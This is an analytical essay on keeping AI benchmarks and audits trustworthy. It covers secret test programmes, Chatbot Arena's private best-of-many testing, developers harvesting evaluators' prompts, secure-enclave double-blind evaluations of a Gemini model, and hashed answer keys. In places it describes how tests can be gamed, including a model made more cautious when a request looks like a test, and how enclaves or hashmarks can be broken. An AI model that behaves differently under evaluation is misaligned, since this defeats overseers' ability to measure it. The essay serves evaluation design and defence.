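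Copyright is the hardest objection to answer, because an auditor's findings could help someone sue. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2023 that copyright scrutiny discourages developers from acknowledging their sources. Legal costs may ruin a small company even if it wins in court. In their 2025 study of licences, Jewitt and colleagues cite Ross Intelligence, which shut down because of the cost of its defence long before a final judgment. Tlaie and Farrell recommend confidentiality agreements with clear penalties, but these may not protect a report from a court order. However, if a developer refuses access because an inspection might reveal unlawful copying, the public has a reason to want the inspection.

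Auditors can find problems that developers have missed. Outsiders found abuse material in LAION's dataset after LAION had filtered its links, and half of a benchmark in Olmo's data after its developers had cleaned it. McGregor and Hostetler add that without controls on who can access test data, nobody can verify that a developer hasn't misused it.

Outsiders could make these discoveries only because the datasets were public. This puts open developers at a disadvantage, because they are criticized for faults that would go unnoticed in a competitor's secret data. That is a good argument for requiring at least a controlled search from every developer whose benchmark scores support a safety claim. Trade secrets and privacy justify limits on what the auditor takes away, but they don't justify refusing to tell her whether her test items are in the data. If a developer refuses to tell her, she should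 report its claim of clean data as unverified.

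## Test programmes that withhold their data from developers

An auditor who can't search a developer's training data can instead try to keep her test items from the developer. Several organisations run permanent test programmes this way. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare two of them with more open tests and ask which parts of a test should be secret.

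### Four programmes

| Programme | Who holds the data | Access to the model | What the public sees | New items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face recognition tests | NIST | Vendors submit algorithms | Error rates and reports for each vendor | Periodic new evaluations |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | NIST and whoever supplied the data | Developers submit models that fit NIST's interface | Scores with measures of uncertainty | New tasks and datasets |
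| AILuminate | MLCommons | Developers' own interfaces, for some systems | Grades and sample prompts | Reserve prompts and new versions |
| SEAL | Scale AI | Developers' own interfaces | Rankings and broad methods | Irregular updates |

The face recognition tests have the longest record. In 2006, NIST ran every vendor's algorithm on the same secret images in the same environment, and it often keeps its images secret even after an evaluation ends. Any vendor may enter. The reports give standard error rates, such as how often an algorithm mistakes two people for the same person, and in 2019 NIST reported how errors varied with race, age and sex. An evaluator can therefore keep test items secret and still publish results for each group. Truong and colleagues call the programme the gold standard in its field, although they cite no measurement of how much tuning the secrecy has prevented. Vendors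 also hand over their algorithms, so the images can stay at NIST, an advantage that tests of chatbots usually lack.

In July 2026 NIST began a similar programme for AI models in general, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). The road map from NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers submit a task and a dataset that others cannot access, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST plans to accept a very limited number of outside tests and models in the first phase, a small number in the second, a large number in the third, and a continuously growing number in the fourth. The road map gives no dates for these phases. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests.

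NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the three tests available at launch, all of which combine text with images:

- 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons
- 10,000 trials on checking variants in the human genome
- 3,000 trials on recognising public safety emergencies

The programme started with results from one model. NIST intends to name every model on its leaderboard, but the overview identifies this one only as "Example Model 1", an open-source release from autumn 2025. In the questions and answers on its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. It also warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to other tasks. Secrecy also depends on the data providers, who presumably keep their own copies.

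AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. Three contractors wrote prompts that invite a chatbot to give harmful answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). MLCommons randomly drew 12,000 prompts for a practice set and another 12,000 for the official test, each with 1,000 per category. Ghosh and colleagues state that a tenth of the practice set is public and the rest is available on request, but MLCommons says on its website that the whole set is public. The official prompts are confidential. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve. If a model does much better on the old official prompts than on the reserve prompts, its developer has probably fitted it to the old ones.

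The practice set shows developers what the test involves, but it also makes the official test easier to prepare for, since both sets come from the same pool. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of a reasoning benchmark, its score rose just as much on the other half. Comparing a model's practice and official scores would reveal whether it had memorised the practice prompts, but not whether it had learned to recognise their style. MLCommons discourages methods that raise scores without making a product safer, and it can ban developers who break its rules.

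MLCommons also keeps secret its grader, a group of models that jointly judge each answer. A developer with a copy could use it to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score. But outsiders can't check a secret grader, and this one makes many errors. According to Ghosh and colleagues, grader error is the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. The grader tends to flag safe answers as unsafe, and the resulting margin of error can span several of the five grades. The top grade allows at most 0.1% unsafe answers, or 12 in 12,000, so even a few false alarms could keep a product from getting it.

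Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, ranks language models on its SEAL leaderboards. Experts write and review unpublished questions in fields such as coding and mathematics, and Scale blocks models that may already have seen them. Truong and colleagues see a conflict of interest because Scale also prepares training data for clients. A client's training data may resemble the test questions even if nobody has leaked any. Outsiders can't examine the questions to check, and Truong and colleagues say only that Scale plans third-party review.

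### The dispute over secrecy

HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, takes the opposite approach. It covers 42 kinds of task with seven metrics, such as fairness and robustness, and publishes almost all its prompts, model answers and scoring programs. Anyone can rerun the test, check the answer key for errors or apply a different scoring rule. Berriche and colleagues needed this kind of access to find errors in the answer keys of cybersecurity benchmarks. Publishing this material increases the risk of contamination. HELM's medical version withholds some items to protect patients.

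Some supporters of full openness would deal with contamination by continually adding new test items. They argue that hiding any part of a test can conceal bias and favours people with privileged access. Some evaluators would instead keep the whole test secret, because models can memorise any items they are trained on. They consider reproducibility less important than an uncontaminated score.

The case for secrecy also draws on economic theory. Truong and colleagues summarise several models in which an evaluator sets the rules and the party being evaluated then decides where to put its effort. These models describe people who are assessed by a predictive program or work under a performance contract, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy.

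Braverman and Garg (2020) studied people who can change their own data, at a cost, to get a better decision from a program. They subtracted these costs from the program's accuracy and showed that the program can do best on this measure only if its decisions are partly random. A hidden test set that changes is also random to the developer. If a test always uses the same 100 public questions, preparing for those 100 covers the whole test. If the auditor draws 100 questions from a pool of 10,000, preparing for 100 of the pool's questions covers one test question on average.

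Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) modelled incentive schemes that hide how much each task counts. If a safety grade combines refusals of harmful requests with good answers to harmless ones, a developer that knows refusals count for 80% of the grade may neglect the harmless requests. If the evaluator instead announces two possible weightings and will pick one at random, the developer has a reason to work on both tasks. Hiding the weighting can work better than the best scheme that discloses it when the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the evaluator which task is easier for it.

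According to Bernheim and Whinston (1998), an evaluator who can't verify some aspects of performance may do better to leave others unspecified. An auditor can get some of this benefit by telling the developer which hazards she will test but not the pass mark, which she fixes beforehand and files with a regulator. Choosing the mark after the results are in would be a bad idea, because it would look arbitrary and might actually be arbitrary.

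In other theoretical models, secrecy has drawbacks. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that hiding a decision rule can make decisions less accurate, particularly if the evaluator doesn't know what the people being evaluated believe the rule is. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that people who pool their experiences can partly work out a hidden rule, so well-connected groups gain more than others. A large developer that enters many models in a secret test could gain a similar advantage over a small developer.

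The conclusions also depend on whether developers respond to a test by gaming it or by improving their models. If training a chatbot to refuse poison recipes makes it safer, an evaluator who hides the fact that the test covers poison gives up some of that improvement. The theoretical case for hiding the exact requests is therefore much clearer than the case for hiding their subjects.

Truong and colleagues reach a similar compromise, in which a test's content is private and its design is public. The content includes the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the formula for combining marks. The design consists of what the test should measure and the evidence that scores do measure it. They base this on the SAT, the American university admissions test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps live questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well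 scores predict university grades.

It is less clear whether the scoring rule should be private. Truong and colleagues want to keep test content private and count the marking rule and the formula as content, but they also say that a transparent design should disclose its scoring criteria. For an audit, the scoring rule should be public. A firm that fails needs to know the standard it failed, and differences in scoring rules are a common reason that auditors disagree. AILuminate's filter problem is a good reason to hide an automated grader, but not the written criteria it applies, which MLCommons publishes.

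Keeping test items private still prevents most outsiders from repeating the test. The programme could give a second auditor the items in confidence, along with the content hash it published before the first run. It could also release some items when it retires them, so that anyone can judge their quality.

### FrontierMath

Secret items protect a test only if its owner is independent of the developers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

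Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It announced FrontierMath in November 2024 but received that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

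The main safeguard against OpenAI training on the FrontierMath problems was a verbal agreement, which Epoch described in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke it. But other developers didn't have the same access to the problems, and outsiders comparing o3's score with theirs had to rely on an unwritten agreement between OpenAI and Epoch, which OpenAI was paying.

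OpenAI would receive the problems in the set of 50 but not the solutions. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published its explanation, so the set could not have supported the announced o3 score. Withholding only the answers is also a limited safeguard, as in Kaggle's contests.

FrontierMath also had many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The change list in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, dated 12 June, records 135 corrected and 12 removed problems, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all models scored higher on the new version but ranked in a similar order.

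Secrecy probably helped these errors survive for a year and a half, since only twelve of the current problems are public. Publishing test items lets outsiders find errors, but someone still has to check for them, so a public test can also keep its errors for a long time. Anyone could read the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI still took about as long to report how many of the hardest ones were broken.

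### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

A developer can raise its score without seeing the test items if it can take a test many times and publish only its best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could do this on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model.

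Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million such contests with answers they collected from the site. They found 27 private model versions that Meta tested in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Developers could withhold the scores of versions they didn't release.

Picking the best of several scores raises the result even when the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. With that margin, chance alone would put the best of 27 identical entries about 20 points too high on average.

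Real versions differ from each other, so a developer can gain more than this. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. Some of that gain is legitimate, because a developer that tests several versions may find one that really is better. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, which is inconsistent.

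The study shows that some developers had an opportunity that others lacked, but not how much any of them gained, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time per developer.

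An auditor could apply both rules to any withheld test. She should also check that the version she tested is the one being sold, which the Arena didn't guarantee. AILuminate's rules forbid developers from advertising a result if the product's weights, standing instructions or safety features differ from those tested.

### Secret prompts on a developer's servers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers during a test receives every question in full and can store them all. Singh and colleagues report that developers who serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data from their models' contests. Cohere's records included 197,217 single-question conversations from about six months.

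Such data can be valuable. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the grader. The table shows each version's win rate against a fixed opponent and its score on the MMLU exam.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on Arena prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
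| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The versions with Arena data improved greatly at answering Arena prompts but not on MMLU. The experiment used one model and one automated grader, and it doesn't show that other developers trained on the prompts they received.

MLCommons lists the exposure of prompts to developers among the known ways AILuminate could fail. Its remedies include never sending prompts to the developer and having the developer's engineers confirm that they won't record them. Such a confirmation is hard to verify, as is compliance with the EU code of practice's ban on storing evaluators' prompts.

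A secret test is therefore most reliable the first time a developer's servers receive it. The auditor with 400 harmful requests could send 100 of them to each new release instead of all 400. The requests would then last for four releases, but each result would have twice the margin of error.

An auditor can avoid exposing her test data if the developer gives her the model. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) built open-source software for this arrangement, described in *AI Evaluation Authorities*. The developer uploads its model, the software runs it on data the developer can't access, and the developer receives only a summary. They demonstrated it on three models that find people's names in text, using a secret list of names from different languages.

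Chadda and colleagues withhold the individual failures so that developers have to fix the general weakness instead of a few examples, but this also prevents developers from checking whether a supposed failure was really an error in the test. The arrangement suits open models and small commercial ones. The largest developers are unlikely to upload their most valuable models to an outsider's computers, although secure hardware might eventually make this acceptable.

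### Tests that are regularly rewritten

New test questions limit the damage from a leak, because the questions a developer collected last year are of little use if this year's are different. Repeated questions weaken this protection. On Chatbot Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a developer with the December prompts already had some of the January test.

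Rewriting a test also makes scores from different years hard to compare. Suppose an auditor replaces most of her questions each year. Model A scored 80% last year, and Model B scores 77% this year. Model B may be worse, or the new questions may be harder.

She can link the two tests by keeping some of the old questions, known as anchor items. Suppose 100 questions appear in both years, and Model A answered 82 of them correctly and Model B 85. This suggests that Model B is slightly better and that the new questions are harder. But if only one of the two models was correct on 15 of the anchors, the three-point lead has a margin of error of almost eight points, so 100 anchors are too few to show which model is better.

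Anchors are also the questions most likely to leak, because the auditor uses them repeatedly. If Model B's developer stored the anchors last year, Model B will do too well on them. The auditor will then overestimate how hard the new questions are and wrongly raise Model B's score.

A safer way to link the scores is to run Model A again on this year's questions. Both models are then tested on the same 500 items, and Model A can't have trained on questions written after its release. This works only if Model A is still available, so an auditor should keep copies of a few open models. One isn't enough because a harder test lowers some models' scores more than others, as happened with the new ImageNet images.

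AILuminate bases every grade except the top one on the ratio of a product's rate of unsafe answers to that of a reference system, which MLCommons derives from the two safest small open models. If new prompts are harder, both rates should rise, so the ratio should change less than either rate. But the reference will probably improve over time. A product with 2% unsafe answers gets "Good" when the reference also has 2%, but only "Fair" when the reference has improved to 1%. Readers therefore need the version number with every grade, and MLCommons requires developers to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete.

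Chatbot Arena links models through shared opponents. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). If A beats B in two contests out of three, and B beats C just as often, their strengths are in the ratio 4:2:1. The formula predicts that A will beat C in four contests out of five, even if the two have never been compared directly.

The prediction assumes that all the contests involve similar prompts, but the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Models that had left the site kept scores based on the older mix. The Arena officially listed 47 of its 243 public models as retired, while Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in contests.

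A simulation tested how retiring models affects a ranking, using four invented models and two kinds of task. One model had a 90% chance of beating another on the first task but only a 20% chance on the second. When the other model was retired before the second task became common, the final ranking of all four changed. The invented differences were large, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted the real ranking.

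Epoch AI avoids this difficulty in a separate benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems by not reporting percentage scores for AI systems. According to its *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI retires each problem once a person or an AI system has solved it, because a later solution would no longer be a discovery. This suits a search for new mathematics, but a hospital checking how often a model gives the wrong dose needs a percentage.

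## Trials in which neither the model nor the test data is revealed

An auditor who tests a commercial model through the developer's interface sends the developer every question she asks. If the developer gives her the model instead, she has its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that any competitor would like to have. Since 2024, a few groups have tried running the model on the auditor's questions inside a sealed-off part of a computer that neither side can look into.

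Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Let P_D be the information the developer wants to keep private and R_D the information it requires from the auditor, and define P_A and R_A likewise for the auditor. The problem exists when P_D ∩ R_A and P_A ∩ R_D are both non-empty, so that each side needs something the other wants to hide. Auditors may want the weights, the training data or a version of the model without safeguards, which developers guard closely. Developers want assurance that an auditor is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to monitor her questions, which they otherwise have no obvious need to read.

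Some developers promise certain customers that they won't store any data. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise, and some test owners don't rely on one. The owners of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, withheld their fully private puzzles from OpenAI's o3, which was tested only on a "semi-private" set that they accept may leak.

A neutral intermediary who sees both sides' material could solve the problem without new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptographic proofs are another option, although the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the developer see the whole audit. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods. The trials so far have relied on special hardware.

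### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts with a key that no software can read out. Even the company that owns the computer sees only scrambled data. This protects one customer from a cloud provider, but a test needs two customers who don't trust each other to share the same enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure for this:

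1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. As the host, it has one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
2. The chip computes a content hash of each layer of software as it loads. It signs the list of hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. This step is called remote attestation, because anyone with the manufacturer's public certificates can check from a distance that a genuine chip signed the list.
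3. The auditor and the developer each compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. Each also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in its signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. If everything matches, each side encrypts its files so that only this enclave can open them. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the auditor uploads her items and her test code.
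5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed outputs to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public record. Its enclave hashes the model, the test code and the dataset, and publishes a signed statement that links these hashes to the result. The auditor gets a hash of the model without seeing the weights.

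The hashes in step 3 are informative only if the auditor knows which software they belong to. If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, anyone can compile it and get the same hash. Otherwise the auditor learns that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.

Step 5 is awkward when the code itself is secret, because a developer's code can reveal the model's architecture and an auditor's code can reveal her method. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. A function that adds two arrays of numbers is safe, for example, because it can't send data over a network.

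Such a list limits where data can go but doesn't reveal what the hidden code calculates. In principle, a developer could use only permitted arithmetic to make the model more cautious whenever a request looks like a test.

The auditor and developer also need to choose the agreed outputs carefully. The auditor with the 400 harmful requests could release only the number of harmful answers, but then her grader would have to run inside the enclave too. If she wants to judge the answers herself, the enclave has to send them to her. The developer has to check that her code can't output the weights.

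### What each party still has to trust

An enclave reduces the number of organisations that the two sides have to trust, but some remain.

| Party | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Auditor | The chip is sound, its maker won't help the cloud provider or the developer to cheat, and the developer uploaded the model it named |
| Developer | The chip is sound, its maker won't help anyone steal the weights, and the agreed outputs don't reveal too much about the model |
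| Reader of the result | All of this, and the auditor's choice of items and grading |

Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the protection would require the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer to conspire. But the lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild and check them. The same software runs on every customer's chip, though, which makes it hard for a cloud provider to use it against one audit.

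An attacker may be able to break into an enclave without the manufacturer's help. Schnabl and colleagues cite research that broke the protection of some enclaves by observing patterns in encrypted memory, by sending malicious interrupts, or by giving the chip false information about where data sits in memory. Once a flaw is public, users can refuse any enclave whose signed report lists an affected version, but this doesn't help an auditor whose test questions have already leaked.

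Parties could run the same audit on two manufacturers' hardware, so that a reader who distrusts one can rely on the other. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the model and the test.

### A prototype with a small open model

Schnabl and colleagues built their system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran the model on ordinary processors instead of the usual graphics chips (GPUs). They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: the MMLU exam, XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages from real users, some of which try to provoke toxic answers). Because memory was limited, they compressed the model's weights from 16 bits each to 4.

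| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Same number of cores, no enclave, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine for the same number of working cores. The paper also reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of the GPU.

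For a small audit, the delay would be a bigger problem than the cost. If the model answered each of the 400 harmful requests with 300 tokens, the run would cost about $7 and take 18 hours, compared with ten minutes on the GPU. If the model reasoned for 10,000 tokens before each answer, the run would take 25 days.

It is less clear how much the compression changed the scores. The table shows a loss of 7.5 points on MMLU, but the models also had different limits on text length. About a tenth of the compressed model's answers were unreadable, and without them it scored 57.4%. The paper's text gives the 16-bit model's score as 54.6%, so the 58.9% in the table may also leave out unreadable answers. In that case, the loss was only about two or three points.

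In a separate test outside the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues compared versions of a model compressed to 2, 4 and 8 bits. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions scored similarly on MMLU (56.2% and 57.5% of readable answers were correct) and were nearly equal on summaries, while the 2-bit version did worse on both. The three versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers to 500 prompts. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that compression may barely affect toxicity, but these counts are too small to support that, since 12 toxic answers are compatible with a true rate between about 1.2% and 4.2%.

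The protocol lets a developer audit a compressed model and sell the full one. An enclave compresses the full model and certifies that the smaller one came from it, but the certificate doesn't prove that the two behave alike. When Li and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions in *SafetyRepro*, most scores changed little, but one changed by more than 20 points.

According to the paper's text, the signed statement covers the model, the test and the result, but in the published pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test. A working system would have to sign the result too, or somebody could attach a false score to a genuine certificate.

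### Double-blind tests of a Google model

The prototype had no real secrets to protect, since the model and all three benchmarks were public. Nor did a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the privacy software PySyft. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture.

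That trial mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. With everyone on a call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such tests in which both the model and the prompts were confidential, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons' safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's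 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

Trask and colleagues describe the AVERI test, which ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with one Nvidia H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts memory. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its own staff judged.

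AVERI's staff did the grading, so the enclave could certify which answers the model gave but not whether they were graded correctly. A second auditor would need the prompts, the answers and the grading instructions to check the grading. The paper is also inconsistent about the version of AILuminate's risk benchmark, giving it as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

The paper doesn't report scores, the number of prompts, the length of the run or the price. The trial therefore shows that the procedure can work, but not how safe the model is. Scores would have been interesting because MLCommons keeps its reserve prompts partly to check whether developers have fitted their models to the old ones. The same grader would have to judge the answers to both the old and the reserve prompts for that check.

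Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed below 5%, a figure that comes from Nvidia and was not measured in the trial. In their experience, legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. They hope software will one day make all the checks as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

They also acknowledge three departures from the ideal design:

- The model relied on Google's own code as well as open-source libraries, and rewriting it would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to an approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
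- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild it and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google, the model's developer, also ran the cloud, supplied code that nobody else could inspect, and vouched for the result of the check. This arrangement would give little reassurance to an evaluator who suspects Google of wanting to steal the prompts, even though the usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider can't see its customers' data without the chipmaker's help.

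The trial still protects much better against accidents than a promise not to store data. With only a promise, a single forgotten log file can put the prompts into the next training run. In the enclave, Google would have had to defeat its own security or hide a leak in its own code, either of which is hard to do by mistake. A different cloud provider and an independent verification service would strengthen the protection against deliberate cheating, even if Google's code stayed partly secret.

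The method also has to work for larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single GPU, but the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters with encrypted connections. According to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could reveal details of the model.

### What a certified score leaves open

If the hardware is sound and the signed statement is complete, an auditor can prove that specific test items, code and model produced a given result, even to people who aren't allowed to see any of the three. This rules out several ordinary failures, such as mixing up two models' results or swapping questions after seeing the answers.

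An enclave's certification doesn't show that the test measures what it should. The enclave would certify the hiring classifier's ten-point gap in wrongful rejections even if the labels reflected the recruiters' prejudice. The certification also doesn't show that the model hadn't already been trained on the test items.

The certificate also applies only to the model tested in the enclave. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer has an incentive to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one, and even an honest developer may update the model a week later.

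Schnabl and colleagues, like Ristea and Mavroudis, propose extending attestation to the public service. The service's enclaves would start only if the model's hash matched the audited one, and each user would get a signed statement linking the model, the audit result, the question and the answer. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such statements in court to prove that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit. The Gemini tests included no attestation of the public service. Providing it would be a big commitment for a large service, since every change to the weights would require a new audit.

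Bucknall and colleagues discuss two objections to keeping an evaluator's work secret at all. One is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a secret test. They find this argument compelling and suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators or that only tests on sensitive subjects should stay secret.

The other objection is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators test them. After METR (then called ARC) examined one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can provide most of this help by giving the evaluator more information about the model. The evaluator might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but she would stay independent. She can also discuss her general approach with the developer without revealing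 any test questions.

### Publishing hashed answers

A much simpler method hides only the answers. Bricman (2023) designed it in *Hashmarks* for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, where a public answer key would teach people that knowledge. The auditor publishes the questions in plain text, along with a hash of each correct answer. Anyone can then ask a model the questions, hash its answers and count the matches, without an enclave or any contact with the auditor.

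Experts write the questions and send them to the auditor with hashes of their answers, so even she doesn't see the answers. She passes each question to the other experts, who send back hashes of their own answers. She keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match.

The hashes match only if the answers are identical character for character, so each question needs one precise answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The invented benchmark DoseTest would not work this way, because its grader accepts any dose within 2% of the correct one. The 400 harmful requests would not work either, because they have no correct answers to hash.

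The main weakness is that an attacker can hash every plausible answer and look for a match. This takes at most two attempts for a yes-or-no question and four for a typical multiple-choice question. Adding a secret random string before hashing would not work, because outsiders must be able to compute the same hash. Bricman instead adds the question's text, which only forces the attacker to repeat the guessing for each question.

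Bricman also recommends a deliberately slow hash function, set to take about a minute per answer on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed, testing a model on 1,000 questions would take about 17 hours. But if the answers were doses in steps of 5 mg up to 2,000 mg, an attacker would have only 400 candidates to try per question and could recover the whole answer key in less than three days with 100 cores.

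A language model makes guessing more efficient because it can suggest likely answers. A model that answers a question correctly only 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of being right at least once in 100 independent attempts, and the attacker can identify the right answer by its matching hash. Bricman replies that such a model already has some of the knowledge, and that the aim is to make an attack require too many resources to be attractive. He also considers revealing only the total number of correct answers, but an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the total changed.

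Like other tests that hide only the answers, a hashmark does little against contamination, because the questions are public.
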